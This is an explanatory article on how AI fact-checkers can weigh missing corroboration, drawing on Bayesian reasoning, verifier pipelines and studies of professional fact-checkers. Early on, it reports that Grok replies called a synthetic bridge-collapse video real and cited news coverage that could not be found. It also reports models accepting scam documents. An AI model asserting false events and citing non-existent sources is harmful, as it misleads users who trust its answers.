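# Teaching AI fact-checkers to reason from absence of corroboration

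## What does it mean to reason from missing corroboration?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. In current systems the software is usually a verifier, which is a language model, typically with a search tool, that takes a claim and returns a verdict. Most research concerns what a verifier should do with the evidence it finds. It is harder to decide what a verifier should do when it looks for corroboration, meaning support from a source that did not get the claim from the original claimant, and finds none. An inference from silence is a decision to believe a claim less because sources that would probably have reported it have not. Journalists routinely draw such inferences, but researchers disagree about whether verifiers should.

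Suppose one person claims that a dam burst near a large city last night and killed forty people, and another claims that a village council voted last night to close its school. Someone searches for both the next morning and finds no article, no official notice, and no post from anyone who was there. Most people would now be fairly sure that the dam story is false, but they would know roughly as much about the school as they did before searching.

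Most of the difference comes from who would have written about each event. A burst dam that kills forty people involves rescue crews, hospitals, the dam's operator and a city of residents with phones, and news agencies would pick it up within hours. For the story to be true, all of them would have to have kept quiet, or the search would have to have missed every report. The council vote may have had nine people in the room, and the minutes may go online in a month or never. Coverage is how reliably a set of sources would find and publish facts of a given kind, and how reliably the checker would then see them. It is very good for burst dams near cities and poor for village councils. The two claims also differ in how likely they were before the search, since deadly dam failures are rare and school closures are common. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,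 combines this initial likelihood with coverage.

Professional fact-checkers reason this way about disasters. Sharon (2026), in *Terrifying bridge collapse over river?*, examined a viral video of a bridge falling into a river with cars and people on it. Sharon wrote that if this had happened, there were "bound to be news reports", but no news report used the footage. Sharon treated this as a hint and looked for more evidence. A railing vanished five seconds into the clip, people on the bridge disappeared, and two detection tools rated the video 95% and 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Users on X had been asking Grok, xAI's AI assistant, about the same video. Of the 17 replies Sharon looked at, 14 called the footage real. Some gave a date, a location and a death toll, and cited coverage by outlets including CNN, Al Jazeera and The Guardian that Sharon could not find. Because those replies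 claimed that coverage existed, they did not consider what its absence might imply.

### Where a verifier loses an empty search

*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes the classical pipeline, in which the system selects a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence from sources it trusts, compares the evidence with the claim, and returns a verdict with an explanation. The paper's own version first splits the claim into atomic parts that it can check one at a time. The dam story would become "a dam burst near the city last night" and "the burst killed forty people". The whole claim is then judged false if any part is false; otherwise, it is unverifiable if any part is unverifiable.

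Newer systems let the model make more of these decisions. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained a small language model to choose its next step. It can reason about what it has seen, send a query to a search engine, open a page, or stop and give a verdict, with a budget of 30 tool calls per claim. This loop allows the model to think about coverage. For example, it could search for the city's emergency service by name, find last night's posts about a kitchen fire, and notice that they do not mention a flood.

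AI fact-checkers usually choose among three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI). NEI means that the given evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, and Wang and colleagues warn in their definition that it "does not imply the claim is false". They also add a fourth verdict for credible evidence that points both ways. A verifier that returns NEI abstains from calling the claim true or false. Under the ordinary reading of these labels, the dam and the school both receive NEI, so a reader of the verdicts cannot tell that one story is almost certainly false.

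*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) splits a verifier into stages, which makes it possible to see where the information that a search found nothing is lost. The system separates searching from the judge, the model call that decides the verdict. In nearly every variant, the judge receives only the claim and at most eight passages.

When a search finds nothing relevant, the judge may still receive a set of passages, because some of the search methods return whatever ranks as most similar to the claim. A search for the dam burst would return passages about other dams, the city's water supply and a flood in 1950. The judge has to determine that none of them is relevant, without a record of what the system searched for. In the variants that search several times, a controller writes follow-up questions and reads the results, so it could in principle detect that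 five well-aimed queries had all failed. But its intermediate answers guide only its next query and are never passed to the judge, which can therefore receive much the same packet after five well-aimed searches fail as after one careless search.

Suppose the judge still concludes "refuted", reasoning that a disaster of this size would be in the news. The program then applies validation rules, one of which requires a refuted verdict to rest on at least one passage that the judge marked as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No such passage exists for the dam, so the program replaces the verdict with NEI. The inference can therefore fail at the handover to the judge, and if it doesn't fail there, the validation step removes it.

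The validation rules can lower accuracy even when evidence is plentiful. Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims against small stores of evidence preselected by human annotators. With the simplest search, the system returned NEI for 34 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, although the evidence packet was complete for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, and the validation rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. On the test's 100 real-world claims, taken from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. These results don't directly measure inference from silence, since the evidence was available, but they show how strongly a cautious design can favour NEI.

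A system's response to an empty search matters more once the system can act. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that AI agents should fact-check the pages they retrieve and need well-defined behaviour for cases where they find no evidence either way. Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models, since superseded, invented documents from scammers and other unreliable sources, and asked whether each document belonged in a summary for the user. The models approved documents from fake charities 99.5% of the time. They could not search in that test, so it measures their credulity and doesn't show how they would respond to a failed search. Still, such an agent will meet pages like an appeal for the victims of the burst dam. Schlichtkrull notes that donations peak right after a disaster, when users want speed and good sources are still scarce.

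### Missing coverage, improbability and source comparison

A skilled checker has three ways to get something out of a search that confirms nothing.

One way to reason from missing corroboration is to treat the missing coverage itself as evidence. The annotation guidelines that Schlichtkrull and colleagues wrote for *AVeriTeC* include the example of a claim that India's central bank had banned ₹2000 notes and introduced ₹1000 notes. The annotator first asked how the bank announces changes to the currency, and found that it posts all official communication on its website. The annotator then looked there for this announcement. The order matters a good deal, because a failed search means little until the checker knows that it covered the place where the report would be.

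A checker can also consider how improbable the claim was to begin with. A claim's prior, or base rate, is its probability before one considers the evidence at hand, and checkers often estimate it from how often similar claims turn out to be true. After floods in Texas, a story spread that rescuers had found three missing girls alive in a hollow tree ten days later. MEAWW's *Three missing girls found alive in hollow tree* counted it against the story that young children surviving for days inside a tree is highly improbable. This reasoning requires no searching, but it is a little risky because improbable rescues do happen.

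The remaining method is triangulation, which means comparing several sources and asking whether they are independent of one another. The hollow-tree story seemed well supported because many blog articles told it, but MEAWW noted that many of these were copies or light rewordings of each other, without bylines or checkable details. A dozen such articles provide about as much evidence as one. Triangulation can therefore show that a search that seemed to confirm a claim found no corroboration, which raises the question of missing coverage again. MEAWW considered that question too, and found that the girls' names appeared in no credible report of missing or rescued children.

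### The case for and against refuting without counter-evidence

Checkers often have stronger evidence than missing corroboration. They may find counter-evidence, a statement in a source that is incompatible with the claim, and false stories about dams frequently come with material that leads to it. O'Rourke (2025), in *No, this video doesn’t show a North Carolina dam breaking*, traced the footage to places such as the Czech Republic and India. VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood; clip is AI-GENERATED* (2026) examined a video of a missile destroying a dam, which a Facebook user had presented as the cause of a real flood, and found that the video was synthetic. The dam story in the running example is a single sentence with no footage to trace, and researchers disagree about what a verifier may do with such a claim.

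One side holds that a verifier should refute a claim only on explicit counter-evidence. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) apply a strict version of this rule in *LLMpedia*. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another model to check claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. They instruct the checker that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and that the verdict is "NEVER" refuted when the evidence does not mention something. A program then scans the explanation for each refuted verdict and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of refuted verdicts.

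Such strictness is needed because corroboration can be missing for many reasons. The event may be too small or too recent for anyone to have written it up, the report may be in another language or behind a paywall, or the search query may have been bad. In Saeed and Razniewski's main result, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of one model's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. If they had counted missing evidence as refutation, the share of "false" claims would have risen from 1.2% to nearly 32%, and much of the increase would presumably have been true details that an encyclopedia leaves out. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) makes the same distinction for a machine-written autobiography covering 366 days. It found that 354 days failed verification, but it reserves the word "fabricated" for the 19 that the documents contradict,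 because an unverified scene may be "real-but-unrecorded". That seems right for private life, which gets little coverage.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) treats the sufficiency of evidence and the truth of a claim as separate questions, because every claim about last night is already either true or false, however little anyone has written about it. On this view, an NEI label accurately describes the documents in hand, and it is a mistake to read it as a statement about what happened.

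Opponents of the strict rule reply that it leaves a verifier unable to refute invented events. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the claim that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. If the claim were true, credible sources would probably report it. Since it is false, nobody has a reason to write that vaccine production will not kill sharks, at least until a fact-checker does. The dam example is even clearer. Newspapers don't report that all the region's dams held overnight, so a verifier that waits for counter-evidence will wait indefinitely.

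Glockner and colleagues also looked at how professionals had refuted 75 false claims on the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. In 20 cases, the fact-checkers had evidence that contradicted the claim itself. In 49, they worked from the claimant's own source, showing for example that it was satire or that it did not support the claimant's conclusion. Only 5 refutations rested on the absence of any trusted support. These figures give critics of the strict rule only limited support, because fact-checkers usually refuted claims without direct contradiction but seldom relied on missing support alone. Perhaps fact-checkers prefer claims that give them something to write about, in which case the sample would contain few claims that were made up without any source.

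Practice elsewhere is mixed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues observe that many fact-checking agencies mark a claim as refuted when no supporting evidence exists, but they tell their own annotators generally not to do this. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast events, lets annotators reject an event as "Fabricated" if "no credible source confirms it". It lists "Unverifiable" as a separate reason, for events that public sources can neither confirm nor refute, but the dam burst would fit both categories.

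*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) names two errors. Over-closure is answering "no" when the record is too incomplete to justify it, as a verifier would if it declared the school vote false. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the record is complete enough for a "no", as a verifier does when it answers NEI for the dam. A verifier that follows the strict rule never over-closes, but it under-closes whenever the record would justify a "no". Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well a verifier can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the rule's defenders have some reason to doubt that it can do so reliably.

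One of Schlichtkrull and colleagues' examples shows how fine the distinction can be. The claim is that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus, and the annotator finds no such announcement. If the search had turned up the same government body's routine announcements, the right label would be refuted, since a shutdown would hardly go unannounced. But the body makes no announcements in English, so the annotator may have missed this one because it wasn't translated, and the right label is NEI. The label depends on the language of an official channel, which has no bearing on whether the government shut anything down. A careful person would check the language, but Saeed and Razniewski expect a naive model to skip that step and treat any failure to mention something as a refutation of it, which is why they wrote their hard rule.

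## When does silence count against a claim?

A careful annotator checks whether an official channel publishes in English because the answer affects how probable an empty search would be if the announcement were real. Bayes' rule turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If H stands for the claim and S for silence, meaning that a search found no report, the rule is:

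$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\neg H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \neg H)}$$

The left side is the odds after the search. The right side multiplies the odds before the search by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of silence if the claim is true divided by the probability of silence if it is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, one above 1 raises them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. So silence counts against a claim exactly when silence is less probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

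*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) illustrates a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's teapot, a china pot orbiting the Sun that is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have seen it even if it were there, so the lack of sightings is not evidence either way.

Silence usually counts against a news claim, if only slightly. If finding a report of a dam burst would make a checker more confident that it happened, failing to find one must make the checker less confident. The probabilities of finding and not finding a report add up to 1, so if a burst makes finding a report more probable, it makes silence less probable by the same amount. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", which holds that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it.

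### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Taken literally, then, the maxim is false. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer traces its first known appearance to an 1895 dispute about boulders. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates brought some out-of-place rocks to England as anchors. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was its moraine, the bank of debris a glacier leaves at its front? The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that a possible moraine had already turned up, and that an ice sheet could have existed without one. Sheppard credited the maxim to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces "in innumerable localities" and there were hardly any. The two positions are compatible, since one missing moraine is much easier to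 explain than a whole country without traces of the sea.

Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) uses fossils to show how weak evidence from absence can be. If palaeontologists look for a form intermediate between two species and don't find it, they have some evidence that the species have separate ancestors, because such a fossil is more probable if the species share an ancestor. This inference is valid but very weak, because few animals fossilise and expeditions find few of those that do, so the search would probably have failed either way. Sober thinks the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because, when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

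The maxim is good advice in such cases. Palaeontologists believed that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out with the dinosaurs, because it disappears from the fossil record 66 million years ago, but someone caught a live one near South Africa in 1938. Pterodactyls disappear from the record too, but scientists don't expect to find a live one, because a flying reptile would be much harder to overlook than a fish. Saeed and Razniewski repeat the maxim in their instructions to their checker. This gives sensible results for the small details that an encyclopedia leaves out, but not for the dam, because the maxim doesn't distinguish a likelihood ratio of 0.9 from one of 0.01.

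### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks warn against the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. The usual example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) pointed out that some versions have the same structure as ordinary inductive reasoning, such as concluding that a drug is safe because tests found no toxic effects. They hold that the textbook examples are weak arguments with a legitimate form.

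On their account, the drug argument depends on the test's sensitivity (the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic), its selectivity (the probability that it shows no effect if the drug is harmless), and how probable it was before testing that the drug was toxic. A web search is also a test. Its sensitivity is the probability that it finds a report of a real event, and its selectivity is the probability that it finds nothing about an event that never happened. Many tests have higher selectivity than sensitivity. If such a test is better than chance and the starting odds are even, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one. This explains why a news report of a burst dam normally settles whether it burst, while the lack of one leaves some doubt.

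Oaksford and Hahn also found in an experiment that people were more convinced by observed effects than by missing ones, and that their judgments depended on whether there had been one test or fifty. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) extended the account to written records, using the term "epistemic closure" for a record that contains everything of the relevant kind. A railway timetable comes close, so if it doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, the train doesn't stop there.

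Closure can also be partial. Suppose Smith hasn't declined an invitation to a staff picnic. If nobody has replied yet, this is very weak evidence that he is coming. If everyone has replied, he will be there. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate conclusions drawn from a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. A positive statement always convinced the students more than a missing entry did, but how convincing a missing entry was depended on the record. The ratings show that people treat closure as a matter of degree, but not whether they judge it accurately, since testing that would require knowing how complete each record was. A verifier needs to judge closure accurately, and most of what it searches is more like the newspaper archive than the timetable.

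### From an event to a search result

The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the probability of a historical report into three questions, which Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies to disputes about early Christianity. They ask how likely it is that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived and come to the attention of historians today. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of a report is at least their product. If all three probabilities are 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%, but if all three are 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

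An argument from silence can fail at a surprising step. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, notes that Pliny the Younger wrote two detailed reports on the eruption of Vesuvius, and neither mentions the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum.

Splitting McGrew's last question in two helps a verifier, because a search engine must index a report before the verifier's search can find it. The table below applies the resulting four links to the dam and the school, using invented inputs. Both claims start at a probability of 20% so that they differ only in coverage, although 20% is far too high for the dam.

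| | Dam burst | School vote |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who could publish it notices | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| They publish it | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| A search engine indexes the report | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The verifier's search finds the report | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a findable report if the claim is true | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Chance of silence if the claim is true | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Chance of silence if the claim is false | 0.98 | 0.98 |
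| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the claim after the search | about 6% | about 19% |

For the dam, multiplying the odds of 0.25 by the ratio of 0.27 gives new odds of about 0.07, or a probability of about 6%. The same empty result barely changes the probability for the school. No single link in the school's chain is hopeless, and the search works four times out of five, but together they leave only a one in ten chance that a real vote would have shown up.

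The 0.98 allows for a 2% chance of finding a report of something that never happened. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) gives an example, an obituary of the elder George Bush that *Der Spiegel* published online by mistake in December 2012, when he was still alive.

The product is only a lower bound because news can travel by more than one route. If residents' posts were a second route for the dam story, as reliable as the first and independent of it, the chance that both would fail would be about 0.07, and the probability of the claim would fall to about 2%. Real routes are rarely fully independent, and a badly worded query could miss reports from both.

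McGrew observed that an argument from silence can be arbitrarily strong. If each of the dam's four links had a probability of 0.99, silence would cut the claim's probability from 20% to 1%. McGrew also thought that historical texts rarely support an argument nearly that strong, because a text can omit something for so many reasons.

Wallach argues that archaeologists often come close. A settlement leaves large amounts of pottery and stone that survive for millennia, and excavators search the soil square by square. Wallach's model includes the chance of detecting a trace if one exists, and the chance that a stray trace lies in a site that nobody inhabited at the time. With illustrative values of 0.8 and 0.1, silence is nearly five times as probable at an uninhabited site as at an inhabited one. This ratio falls to about 1.2 if archaeologists only walk over the surface, with a detection chance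 of 0.2, and to 1.1 for a fossil hunt with a detection chance of 0.1. Wallach's ratio is the inverse of the one in the table, so higher numbers mean stronger evidence against the claim. On this scale the dam scores 3.6 and the school 1.1, so searching for the dam is somewhat like an excavation, while searching for the school vote is much closer to a fossil hunt.

The model also shows when a checker should discount a find. Excavators at Et-Tell, which scholars generally identify with the biblical city of Ai, found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. They reported a few sherds that might have been from those periods, but archaeologists later dismissed them as out of context. Suppose that stray traces turn up at half of all uninhabited sites and that the chance of finding traces at an inhabited site is 0.8. A find is then only 1.6 times as probable at an inhabited site as at an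 uninhabited one, whereas finding nothing is 2.5 times as probable at an uninhabited site, so finding nothing is more informative. A verifier that counts every web page as a report has the same problem with stories like the three girls in the hollow tree, because blogs copied that story whether or not it was true.

Wallach also warns that silence is evidence about the place searched, and that applying it to other places takes a further inference. For years, many excavations in the Americas found no human traces older than 13,500 years, and archaeologists took this as support for a late arrival, until finds elsewhere strongly challenged it. Similarly, a verifier that finds no corroboration on English-language pages has not shown that there is none in other languages.

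Second-hand silence involves a longer chain of events. In 1874, Walter Cassels argued that the bishop Papias had not known the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentioned that Papias referred to them. Milstead points out that this argument depends on six links, since Papias and Eusebius would each have had to notice the fact and record it, and both records would have had to survive. If each link has a probability of 0.95, silence raises the probability that the Gospels lacked authority in Papias's day from 50% to almost 79%, but if each has a probability of 0.6, it rises only to about 51%. A verifier faces the same problem when it reads a daily news summary instead of the newspapers behind it. The news itself often passes through several sources, and Pedersen and Kallestrup note that national news agencies rely on global ones, which rely on reporters in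 the field.

### What has to be true of the sources

People usually reject a wild rumour without multiplying probabilities, by thinking something like *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, the title of a 2011 paper by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. His earlier book, *Relying on Others* (2010), gives five conditions that make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided that it is true and not true by luck. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, explains them using the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because she would have heard about it from the *New York Times*. Each condition can be turned into a question about a verifier.

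First, the verifier must be able to name an outlet or authority that tends to report such things. It could name the emergency service and several news agencies for the dam, but perhaps only the council for the school.

The source must also cover the subject reliably, which means that it finds and publishes most facts of that kind. If a local paper covers only one council meeting in five, its silence about last night's meeting means little.

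Silence counts against a claim only if enough time has passed, given how fast the source works and how soon a person would expect to hear. Someone might reasonably expect news of a war within an hour, for example. A verifier therefore needs to know when the event supposedly happened and what time it is now. An empty search is informative the morning after an alleged dam burst, but not ten minutes after it.

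The source must also be silent. To establish this, the verifier must have searched that source and been able to recognise a report that used another name for the dam. A search that returns eight passages about other dams doesn't establish that the emergency service posted nothing.

Finally, the person must be able to receive a report if there is one, so Victoria's internet connection has to work. Similarly, the verifier's search tool must index the source, the verifier must search in the right language, and whatever gives the verdict must see the results. In most variants of Pavlíček and colleagues' system, the judge could not tell whether these conditions were met.

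Goldberg separates justified belief from knowledge. To be justified, a person must be sensitive to the social conditions that make reports likely, such as how newsrooms work. A person can then reasonably believe "I would have heard" on an occasion when it is false. If the *Times* could not report on wars for one hour, and Victoria happened to wonder about Canada during that hour, she would still be justified in trusting its silence. By this standard, a verifier that calls every unconfirmed claim false is right about the dam but not justified, because it would also have called the claim about the school false. People can lack this sensitivity too, and Bayruns García's main concern is that racial injustice can leave them wrongly confident that they would have heard.

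Pedersen and Kallestrup merge the conditions on existence, reliability and time into one, which they call epistemic coverage. To include sources that don't publish anything, such as eyesight, they word it as a requirement that the source track whether something is so and make the evidence available. They argue that if coverage is good, then for a high proportion of claims in the field, a person has evidence for the claim through that source if and only if the claim is true.

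Suppose someone relies on such a source and has no good evidence for a claim. By the principle, the claim is not true, so its negation is true. The principle also applies to the negation, so this person has good evidence that the claim is false. In a well-covered field, lacking evidence for a claim therefore amounts to having evidence against it. This is an argument against requiring explicit counter-evidence before a verifier can refute a claim. By this reasoning, the silence is evidence against the dam story. But the argument depends on the phrase "a high proportion", and it doesn't help with fields that are covered only moderately well, where the degree of coverage has to be estimated.

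### When a source has a reason to stay quiet

Silence can also count in favour of a claim. Young and colleagues consider someone who says nothing when a partner accuses them of having an affair. The accused person would probably deny a false accusation, but may not want to lie about a true one. Silence is therefore more probable if the accusation is true, so the likelihood ratio is above 1.

In Young and colleagues' model, a biased source wants others to believe a claim. If it believes the claim itself, it says so. If not, it lies when it can get away with it and stays quiet when accuracy matters. A source may also stay quiet because it doesn't know the answer, so an expert's silence is more informative.

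The researchers gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants became less confident in the answer the politician would have wanted to give. The effect was larger for the finance minister than for a junior member of parliament, and larger when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than in the street. A separate group of 49 supplied starting probabilities, and the model's predictions from these explained 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues. The fit is impressive, but it covers only eight averages from one fictional scenario. The study also measured how people interpret silence, and real politicians may ignore questions for more mundane reasons.

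The dam's operator might be in the politician's position. Suppose a journalist asks whether the dam is intact and gets no reply. If the operator would answer nine times out of ten when the dam is fine, but only four times out of ten after a burst, silence is six times as probable after a burst. On its own, that would raise the probability of a burst from 20% to 60%. A verifier that treated the operator's silence as one more missing report would lower its estimate when it should raise it. This only applies once someone has asked, since operators don't usually announce that their dams are intact.

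Sources can also leave the part that matters out of what they publish. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A checker would have to ask why the report gives no overall figure.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

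Nobody has measured the four links for dam bursts or council votes, and a critic could say that the arithmetic only makes a hunch look precise. John Lange raised a similar objection about history in 1966, writing that it would be difficult or impossible to find the probabilities for a historical event, which may be the only one of its kind. He did not reject arguments from silence. According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, he thought that they are never conclusive, that they must be judged case by case, and that historians should work out guidelines with the help of a probability logician.

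Strevens adds to the objection that everyone can agree a failed fossil hunt is some evidence against the intermediate form, but not on how much. That depends on where the animal lived, what hunted it and how its remains might have fossilised, and scientists will disagree about all of these. Unless they agree on how strong the evidence is, they can't choose between concluding that the animal probably never existed and concluding that they "have not looked nearly hard enough". Finding a fossil, however, settles the question whatever one believes about the animal's habits, because an animal that never existed can't leave one. Strevens suggests that statisticians use the maxim to mean that missing evidence can be a reason to doubt something but isn't objective evidence. He is interpreting their view more than defending it. One of its consequences is that no amount of fruitless searching would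 count as scientific evidence unless the search were complete, which he calls "a rather extreme doctrine".

The objection has some force against verifiers. Readers can check a document that a verifier quotes to refute a claim, but if the verifier refutes the claim because the chance of a report was 0.73, they can only ask where that number came from.

One reply, from Milstead, is to take the strongest and weakest probabilities that anyone could reasonably grant and see what follows from each. Even with large errors in the estimates, silence counts much more heavily against the dam than against the school. If all four of the dam's links drop to 0.8, its probability after the search is 13% instead of 6%. If each of the school's links rises by 0.1, its probability falls from 19% to 17%. A verifier can rank claims by how surprising silence would be using only the fact that disasters near cities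 get far more coverage than village meetings, which nobody seriously disputes.

A verdict needs more precise estimates than a ranking does. Take a claim that a fire damaged a factory in a medium-sized town, again with a prior of 20%. If its four links could each be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, its probability after an empty search could be anywhere from 8% to 16%. A verifier that refutes claims below 10% could refute this one or not, depending on the values it guessed. Rough values are good enough for ranking claims and for judging those with probabilities near 0% or 100%, but for many claims in between, NEI is the right verdict.

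Some of the guessing can also be avoided. Lange was worried about unique events, but news events usually have precedents. Someone could take a hundred real dam failures, check how many a standard search would have found by the next morning, and use that share in place of the product of four guesses. Wallach similarly argues that when an excavation is thorough and traces should be plentiful, there are few other explanations for finding nothing, and people who start from different assumptions reach much the same conclusion.

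Brewer thinks silence can be useful even when a report was never very likely. Many geologists believe certain rocks form only where tectonic plates collide. These rocks are missing from the record before about a billion years ago, and the geologist Robert Stern concludes that plate tectonics in its present form had not yet begun. Traces that old often disappear, so on the usual account their absence should count for little. Brewer argues that geologists should still treat it as evidence, because doing so makes them investigate whether the rocks would have survived. This seems a good reason to investigate further but a poor reason to lower one's confidence in the meantime. On this view, a verifier would use the school's silence to choose its next query and leave the verdict at NEI.

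One of Stern's arguments would work well as such a query. Traces of plate tectonics survive from before and after the gap, so Stern infers that traces from the gap would have survived too, unless something unusual destroyed them. A verifier can run the same check on a source. If the emergency service posted about a traffic accident yesterday evening and a kitchen fire this morning, its account was working before and after the night when the dam supposedly burst. But if the council's website has no minutes from any meeting this year, the verifier can't infer anything from the lack of a record of the vote.

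## How do professional fact-checkers work, and can their method be taught?

Checking the emergency service's posts only helps someone who thinks to look there. Professional fact-checkers know a lot about where to look, and education researchers have studied their habits in the hope of teaching them to other people. If someone can write those habits down as a procedure, an AI verifier might be able to follow it too.

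Most of this research is about lateral reading, which means quickly leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its claims. Someone who reads vertically stays on the page and judges it by its contents and appearance. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) drew this contrast in *Lateral Reading* after watching 45 people evaluate websites.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students compared

The two education researchers recruited 10 fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, 10 historians with PhDs, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University, which rejected 95% of its applicants. Historians judge the reliability of documents for a living, though mostly on paper. Each participant sat at a laptop with live websites and thought aloud while a researcher recorded the screen. They could follow links, open new tabs and search as they normally would.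 Each session took about 45 minutes and had six tasks, three of which the paper covers.

In one task, participants judged two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article has an abstract, references and a doctor's byline, and it advises schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on a particular group. Participants had up to five minutes for each site. They got two points for a specific, correct description of the organisation, one for a vague or undecided answer, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two organisations were equally trustworthy.

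Every fact-checker scored 2 on the College's site, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. When asked which site was more reliable, all the fact-checkers chose the Academy's, half the historians would not commit to either, and 60% of the students chose the College's.

One fact-checker, Checker C, looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then typed the organisation's name into Google. Its Wikipedia entry described a socially conservative association founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry also linked to a newspaper story and reports from two civil rights groups. After a minute and twenty seconds he returned to the article and started on the abstract. He stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out", which he said was often code for gay students and students of colour, and added that he would never have known this from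 the article alone. He reached his conclusion in under two minutes. Wineburg and McGrew call this search before reading "taking bearings", after hikers who consult a compass before entering an unfamiliar forest.

Most of the historians read the article closely, a habit that had served them well in archives. Seven of the ten commented on its references, which they took as a sign of quality. One never left the page and decided that the article was "pretty reliable" because an expert had written it and it cited other experts. The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds, while nine of the students never left the site.

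Another task used minimumwage.com, which argues against raising the minimum wage. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs the site through the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. In the last of the three tasks, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California school students who sued over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The table gives the mean scores.

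| Task | Maximum score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the College's site | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judge the Academy's site | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Find out who is behind minimumwage.com | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find and verify who funded the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The lawsuit task is the only one of these on which the fact-checkers were slow, averaging 2 minutes and 8 seconds to reach an answer, compared with 1 minute and 42 seconds for the students. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a teachers' union's website about the case and accepted it without comment. Checker D took 50 seconds. She read the results page for nearly 20 seconds before clicking on anything, skipped the union's website and three results connected with Welch's own organisation, and opened three news reports and Wikipedia. She found the name in Wikipedia and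 confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. Wineburg and McGrew use the term "click restraint" for reading the results before choosing one.

Click restraint should also help a checker who finds nothing, because a full page of results shows which kinds of outlet the search reached. One historian in the lawsuit task spent nearly three minutes searching the original court filing for the name of whoever was paying the lawyers, and ran out of time without an answer. The filing never mentioned Welch, who was paying them. A court filing presumably has little reason to include that name, so the historian couldn't have learned much from its absence.

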